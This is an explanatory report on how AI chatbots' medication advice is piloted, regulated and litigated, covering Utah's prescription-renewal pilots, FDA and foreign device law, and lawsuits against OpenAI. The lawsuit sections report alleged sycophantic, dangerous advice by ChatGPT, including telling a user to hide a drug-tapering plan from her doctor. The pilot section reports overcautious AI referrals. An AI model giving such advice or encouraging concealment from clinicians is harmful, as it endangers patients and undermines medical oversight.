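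The monthly sample in the third stage has a similar limit. If the system made one severe error a month, it would take seven months of 10% samples to have a better-than-even chance of catching one. Physicians also review every side effect and escalation, which should catch many errors sooner, provided that patients report problems. Acne is a sensible place to start because the company can learn from mistakes that are unlikely to be fatal.

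In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

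The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, TechTarget reported. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. They also judged 31% of the AI's referrals to a physician to be overly cautious, which the state called "appropriate and welcome" for a new system. Reporting the two figures separately is good practice, because a combined agreement rate would not show whether the system recommended renewals too readily or referred too many patients to physicians.

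About three months into that pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had sent two monthly reports and rated none of its disagreements with clinicians above "minor-to-moderate" medical risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. A clinician still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the absence of serious incidents didn't show how the AI would perform alone.

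National Law Review notes that the required measurements also include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. Neither can substitute for a safety measure, because a patient may be satisfied with a fast renewal of a drug that is damaging their kidneys. In a letter to Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication of the medicine.

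A developer of a medication chatbot could adopt the same stages. Pharmacists could approve every reply before it reaches the first few hundred users, then review later replies after they are sent. The riskiest medicines would stay in the first stage longest. This is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot that already has millions of users. The Utah companies know who their patients are and can contact them when a reviewer finds a mistake, but a chatbot's developer may discover a dangerous answer weeks after the person has closed the app.

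## How regulators and courts treat medication advice from chatbots

Whether a company needs a regulator's permission to offer medication advice through a chatbot depends mainly on the product's intended purpose, which is the use the company claims for it. Software sold to tell patients which tablets to take is probably a medical device under US, EU, UK and Australian law. But if a company says its general-purpose chatbot isn't for diagnosis or treatment, it can currently release the chatbot without prior review, even though the chatbot can answer many of the same questions. Patients and bereaved families are now asking California courts to hold OpenAI responsible for alleged harm, using largely untested legal theories.

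### The US definition of a device

Suppose someone photographs a loose white tablet and a chatbot replies, "That's citalopram 40 mg. You can take it tonight." The first sentence identifies the tablet, and the second gives treatment advice.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. Advice to take an antidepressant is clearly about treatment, so the dispute is over whether a general-purpose chatbot is "intended" for that use.

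OpenAI's statement that its health product isn't for diagnosis or treatment doesn't settle that argument. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students, points out that the FDA can use other evidence of intent, including a product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. It concludes that a health chatbot with no real safeguards against requests for a diagnosis is intended to diagnose.

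That conclusion goes too far, because a search company also knows that people look up pills and symptoms, and this alone doesn't make its search box a device. Better evidence that a chatbot is a device would be a feature that imports a user's medication list and recommends changes, or an advertisement in which a parent uses the chatbot to check a child's dose. By that measure, OpenAI's health product is closer to being a device than an ordinary chat window is, because it can use people's medications and lab results in its replies. Two days after the launch, McCarty (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI had largely escaped the FDA's oversight until then.

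The FDA can regulate a product's medical device functions without regulating the rest, so a chatbot's harmless uses don't exempt its other uses from regulation.

### Why the exemption covers pharmacists but not patients

In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the exclusions include electronic patient records and certain tools that support clinical decisions. To be excluded, a decision-support tool must meet four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January.

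The table applies the conditions to the citalopram reply.

| Condition | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | Unclear. The FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, which might include a photograph of a pill |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Doubtful if the facts come from the model's memory, because the FDA expects sources such as approved labels and clinical guidelines |
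| It supports a health professional | No, because the user is a consumer |
| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation | No, for the same reason. The FDA also excludes urgent decisions, such as what to do after an overdose |

The third condition alone rules out the exemption. The FDA adds that software that gives recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device.

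The same program can therefore be exempt when offered to health professionals but count as a device when offered to consumers. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a checker that lets a health professional enter several drug names and see known interactions. The agency advises makers to link these interaction alerts to a current source, such as DailyMed. This exemption wouldn't apply to an identical checker offered to consumers.

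The FDA also gives the example of an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected activity. The agency classes the app as a device because the user isn't a professional and the decision is urgent.

A pharmacist can check a recommendation against the patient's record and reject it, which a patient may not be able to do. The FDA also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or overlook something the computer left out. The second mistake is especially relevant to chatbots because many of the dangerous faults in their answers are omissions.

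The January revision changed little for consumers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the then commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but the law firm saw no fundamental shift. The guidance gives makers of professional tools, but not consumer tools, more freedom to offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

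### What the FDA chooses not to enforce

Software can meet the definition of a device without needing the FDA's permission. In its 2022 policy on device software, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the rules for functions that help patients manage their own conditions "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". One example is a reminder to follow a dosing schedule that someone else has set. The agency also lists software that reports drug interactions and related safety information as low-risk. However, it intends to oversee software that analyses a patient's details and recommends a treatment to that patient.

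A second guidance document from January 2026 covers low-risk general wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes it as a partial response to uncertainty about products such as wellness chatbots. Companies should avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management if they want to stay within this policy, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The policy could cover a chatbot that suggests a regular bedtime, but not one that tells someone to take citalopram.

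The next table shows how these policies would probably apply to different replies. The FDA hasn't made these decisions about any particular chatbot, and its guidance isn't binding.

| Reply | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "The markings match citalopram 40 mg, an antidepressant" | General information, unless the company promotes the chatbot for treatment decisions |
| "It's 9 pm, when your label says to take this" | A reminder, for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules |
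| "Citalopram and ibuprofen together can increase bleeding. Ask your pharmacist" | Possibly a device, but low-risk enough that the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| "With your liver disease, take half a tablet" | Treatment advice for a particular patient, which the FDA oversees if the function is a device |
| "Take six units of insulin now" | A device function, close to the FDA's own example |

The policy is least satisfactory for the third reply, because the function that gives this warning could also wrongly tell someone that a dangerous combination is safe.

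If software is a device, its maker must follow rules on registration, quality control, labelling and reporting problems, unless an exemption applies. For most devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes, the maker must also notify the FDA before sale. Class III devices need full approval.

A company that offers users a medical device function through a website or subscription counts as its manufacturer, but a supplier of general computing services or development kits doesn't. A start-up that built a dosing app on OpenAI's models would therefore probably have to meet the device rules itself.

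### What the FDA has said since January

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper contains 26 questions, proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the agency has legal authority for the ideas it describes.

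One part of the paper would rank software by how independently it acts. The levels, from lowest to highest, are information that doesn't direct the user to act, information that does, supervised action and fully autonomous action. Naming the tablet as citalopram would be on the first level, and telling the person to take it on the second. For medicines, this distinction is more useful than whether the company calls its product a health tool.

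The FDA also suggests testing such devices partly the way medical schools test doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical settings. The Oxford trial showed that a benchmark of exam questions alone wouldn't be enough.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes another proposal, which would let companies that build general models give the FDA confidential information about those models. Device makers could then refer to that information in their own applications. This would help the developer of a medication app who can't see how the underlying model was trained, but it wouldn't by itself require the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to submit that chatbot for review.

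Products with language models can get clearance under the existing system. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the company UpDoc received a clearance letter in December 2025 for what it calls the first device software with a patient-facing language model. This seems to conflict with a September 2026 report in MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but UpDoc's software may have been cleared and not yet widely used. Clinicians deploy the software as part of a patient's care, so its clearance doesn't show that a chatbot that takes any question from any user could also be cleared.

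### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

European law relies even more on the maker's claims. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Evidence of that purpose comes from the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Customers' actual use isn't on the list, so a general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims is probably not a medical device, even if many people ask it about their medicines.

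An app sold to tell consumers whether to take a tablet would probably be a medical device. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. That software was for doctors, so it might have been exempt in the United States. Under the EU regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale.

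The EU AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to medical device law. If an AI product is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, the Act treats it as high-risk and adds requirements for things such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act separately lists other high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. But a general-purpose chatbot that falls outside device law doesn't become high-risk just because it answers a question about ibuprofen. Its maker still has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and makers of general-purpose models have separate duties. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and loosening how they apply to medical devices, so developers should check which version is in force.

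In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said that a general language model with no medical claims was unlikely to be a medical device, but that one built for or directed at a medical purpose was likely to be. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration also looks at whether the maker intends a medical purpose. Like the FDA, it has an exemption for decision-support software that covers advice to professionals but not to patients.

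The results for the citalopram example are similar in all four places:

| Place | General chatbot with no medical claims | Consumer app sold to advise on taking tablets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Disputed, with no FDA review before release at present | A device, which the FDA oversees if the advice is specific to the patient |
| European Union | Probably not a device | A device, normally with independent assessment, and high-risk under the AI Act |
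| United Kingdom | Probably not a device | Probably a device |
| Australia | Probably not a device | Probably a device |

The difficult cases don't fit clearly into either column. If a company said in its terms that its chatbot wasn't for medical use but ran an advertisement showing the chatbot telling someone to take a pill, regulators in all four places could use the advertisement as evidence of a medical purpose.

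### US state law

States regulate medication advice mainly by licensing the people who give it. California forbids anyone to practise medicine without a certificate. Since January 2026, another California statute has extended rules on professional titles to AI. The statute, quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), bans terms in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed human professional is giving the advice.

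This rule prohibits a kind of deception that could make people trust bad advice, but it doesn't set a standard for the advice itself. A chatbot that introduced itself as "your pharmacist, Dr Lee" would probably break the rule, but one that identified itself as an AI and recommended a fatal dose probably wouldn't.

California also exempts some unlicensed health practitioners from the ban on practising medicine if they disclose that they have no licence, but the exemption doesn't protect someone who recommends stopping a prescribed drug. If courts apply the ban to chatbots, a disclaimer would therefore be unlikely to protect a company whose chatbot gave that advice.

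Pharmacy laws are harder to apply to chatbots because they typically license the people and businesses that dispense medicines and counsel patients. Chatbots don't dispense medicines, and friends and websites answer questions about medicines without a licence. But a chatbot that reviewed a patient's full medication list and recommended changes would be doing much of what a pharmacist does, and it is unsettled how pharmacy laws apply to it.

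#### Utah's draft bill

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a draft Utah bill, dated 24 November 2026, would regulate AI in medical care and require patients to be told when certain systems are in use. The bill would also set out who can be legally responsible when an AI error harms a patient, including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations. It isn't law and may change.

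Liability rules may matter more to consumers than disclosure rules. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT already knows that an AI is answering, but may not know whom to hold responsible for a wrong dose. Responsibility is even less clear if a pharmacy's app runs on another company's model.

McDermott's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains that Utah's disclosure rules for generative AI treat licensed occupations differently from other businesses whose AI interacts with consumers. The state can also adjust rules for one product for a limited, supervised period, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Utah used this power for the prescription-renewal pilot.

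#### A licence for AI services

The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states from the Cicero Institute, a US policy organisation, proposes licensing clinical AI as a professional service. It would distinguish informational systems from autonomous ones and preventive uses from critical ones. A new state board would oversee the licensing system, but any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market would need a two-thirds vote. That would slow the board's response if a licensed AI turned out to be dangerous.

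Forty-eight states together have more than 200 laws on AI, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, but most deal narrowly with transparency, consumer protection and children's safety. Their future is uncertain because a December 2025 presidential order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan blame ChatGPT for advice about combining drugs and about stopping an epilepsy medicine. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, brought a third suit. He alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, advised him to stay in a recliner, and dismissed his groin pain hours before blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. The legal theories in his case could apply equally to incorrect dosing advice, though the case isn't about a medicine.

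The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the Winters case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Nelson's parents had made a similar claim two months earlier. In another recent suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

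#### Defective design

Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Winters argues that GPT-4o fails both tests. The alleged defects include its agreeableness, its memory of earlier chats and a human-like style that encouraged trust. He alleges that a safer design was possible because OpenAI could already cut off conversations about copyrighted material and could have done the same in a medical crisis.

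Ending the conversation isn't clearly safer, since it could leave a sick person without advice. A stronger alternative for him to propose would be a chatbot that gives an urgent referral and won't withdraw it.

The court may first have to decide whether ChatGPT's advice is a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the law covers physical products, not the ideas in a book. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

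Courts could treat a chatbot that names a pill like the encyclopedia, because it provides words that the user may misapply, or like a chart, because it is a tool that people rely on for a specific technical result. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over Character.AI, a companion chatbot, to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This early ruling in another state doesn't bind the California courts, but it suggests why the plaintiffs concentrate on features such as memory and agreeableness instead of individual false statements.

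#### Failure to warn

Winters says the only label on the product was a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. He argues that OpenAI should have warned specifically about dangerous medical advice.

To win on this point, Winters would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. His complaint describes an answer in October 2024 that advised him to consult a healthcare provider, and alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations went on. OpenAI could point to the early warning as proof that he knew the risk. Winters could reply that advice is a poor safeguard if it becomes rarer just as someone starts to depend on the chatbot.

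#### Practising without a licence

Several of the plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports this claim in the Wan case, and Bloomberg Law reports it in the Nelson case. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for Nelson's parents, argued in a Tech Justice Law press release that a licensed doctor who gave the same advice would face severe legal consequences.

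Winters uses the licensing laws to support a claim of negligence. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the plaintiff shows that:

1. the defendant broke a law
2. this caused the injury
3. the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury
4. the plaintiff is someone the law was meant to protect.

OpenAI would then have to prove that it had taken proper care. This would greatly help Winters, because he wouldn't have to show exactly where the company's training or testing went wrong. But the first step depends on whether a company practises medicine when its software generates advice.

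The newer statute on professional titles may not apply to Nelson's or Winters's case, because courts don't usually apply a new duty to earlier conduct. According to the complaint, the statute took effect in January 2026, after Nelson died in May 2025 and Winters was injured that July. The timing would fit Wan's case better, since her alleged plan for stopping her medicine began on 16 January 2026, but her parents would still have to show that ChatGPT implied it was a licensed human.

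#### Causation

The plaintiffs have to connect the advice to the harm, which may be the hardest part of the Wan case. EconoTimes reports that, according to the complaint, the concentration of lamotrigine in her blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, compared with a laboratory range of 3 to 14. This supports the claim that she had stopped taking the drug or greatly reduced her dose, but it doesn't show whether she would have done so without ChatGPT.

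The drug's label could help either side. It generally advises reducing lamotrigine over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan was for about 25 days, so OpenAI could argue that the schedule was no faster than the label allows. Her parents could answer that the label's schedule is for prescribers who have already decided that stopping the drug is appropriate, and that ChatGPT allegedly advised her to hide the plan from her doctor.

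#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT isn't a substitute for medical care, that the version Nelson and Wan used is no longer available, and that newer versions respond better.

The last two points matter most for what a court might order. Retiring a model doesn't undo an injury, but it weakens the case for ordering changes to that model. The first point resembles the intended-purpose argument in device law, but in a product liability case a manufacturer can be responsible for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. Millions of people ask health questions every day, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen this use.

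OpenAI could also argue that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Section 230 argument looks weaker for ChatGPT than for a web forum, because OpenAI's own model generates the answers.

LegalReader's *Family Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Death* (2026) reports that Nelson's parents are suing for money and also asking the court to halt ChatGPT Health until outside reviewers find it safe. If they succeeded, a state court would be requiring a kind of review that the FDA has not required.

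No court had decided the Wan family's claims when EconoTimes reported on them in late October. An earlier suit accused OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence, and McGuireWoods (2025) called its legal theories untested. The medical cases rely on many of the same theories.

#### Claims by attorneys general

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege, among many other things, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice. The Florida Attorney General relies on both a state consumer-protection statute and common law. OpenAI has replied that it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

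These cases could be easier to prove in one respect, because a state alleging deception can focus on what the company told the public and generally doesn't have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular death. But medical advice is only one of many complaints in these suits, so a settlement could concentrate on children's safety and leave answers about medicines largely unchanged.

### Whether chatbots should need review before release

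Winters's lawyers argue that AI products should have to pass a safety evaluation like the one for medical devices before the public can use them. They cite the test of ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care, but its error rate in emergencies is weak evidence about the quality of its medication advice.

A better argument for review than any single error rate is that products posing the same danger to patients face different rules. A company that sells patients an insulin calculator has to show the FDA that it works, but a company can release a general-purpose chatbot that calculates the same dose without showing anyone its test results. Lawsuits may compensate some patients, but only after they have been harmed and only if they can prove the cause.

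The intended-purpose test also gives companies a bad incentive. A developer that adds a pill database, tests the chatbot with pharmacists and advertises the results is more likely to count as a device manufacturer than a competitor that does none of this and includes a disclaimer.

Opponents argue that treating general information as a device would cut off useful help. Companies update their models every few months, and if each update needed a new review, they might block all questions about medicines. Someone who wanted to know at midnight whether their cold remedy contained paracetamol would get no answer, even though the information is printed on the box. The reasoning for treating chatbots as devices could also extend to search engines and books. It is also unclear how much safety a review would add, because a chatbot that passed a test of single questions could still give in to a user's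 pressure over several weeks.

These objections are strong against reviewing every answer that mentions a medicine, but much weaker against reviewing advice for a particular patient to take, change or stop one. The FDA's discussion paper already separates information from directions to act, and the agency's existing policies have it assess individual functions. A general-purpose chatbot could continue to read labels, explain side effects and warn about interactions without prior review. Its maker would need evidence of safety before allowing it to calculate a patient's dose or write a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug.

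The boundary would still be hard to enforce, because a user can turn general facts into a personal plan by asking a few more questions. Regulators would have to test whole conversations and would need a way to act against a company that disclaims medical use while its product keeps giving personal directions.

Classifying a chatbot as a medical device could also make it harder for injured people to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval through the strictest route bars many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most software takes a less demanding route that gives much weaker protection against such claims, but a company facing a series of lawsuits might decide that full approval is worth the cost.
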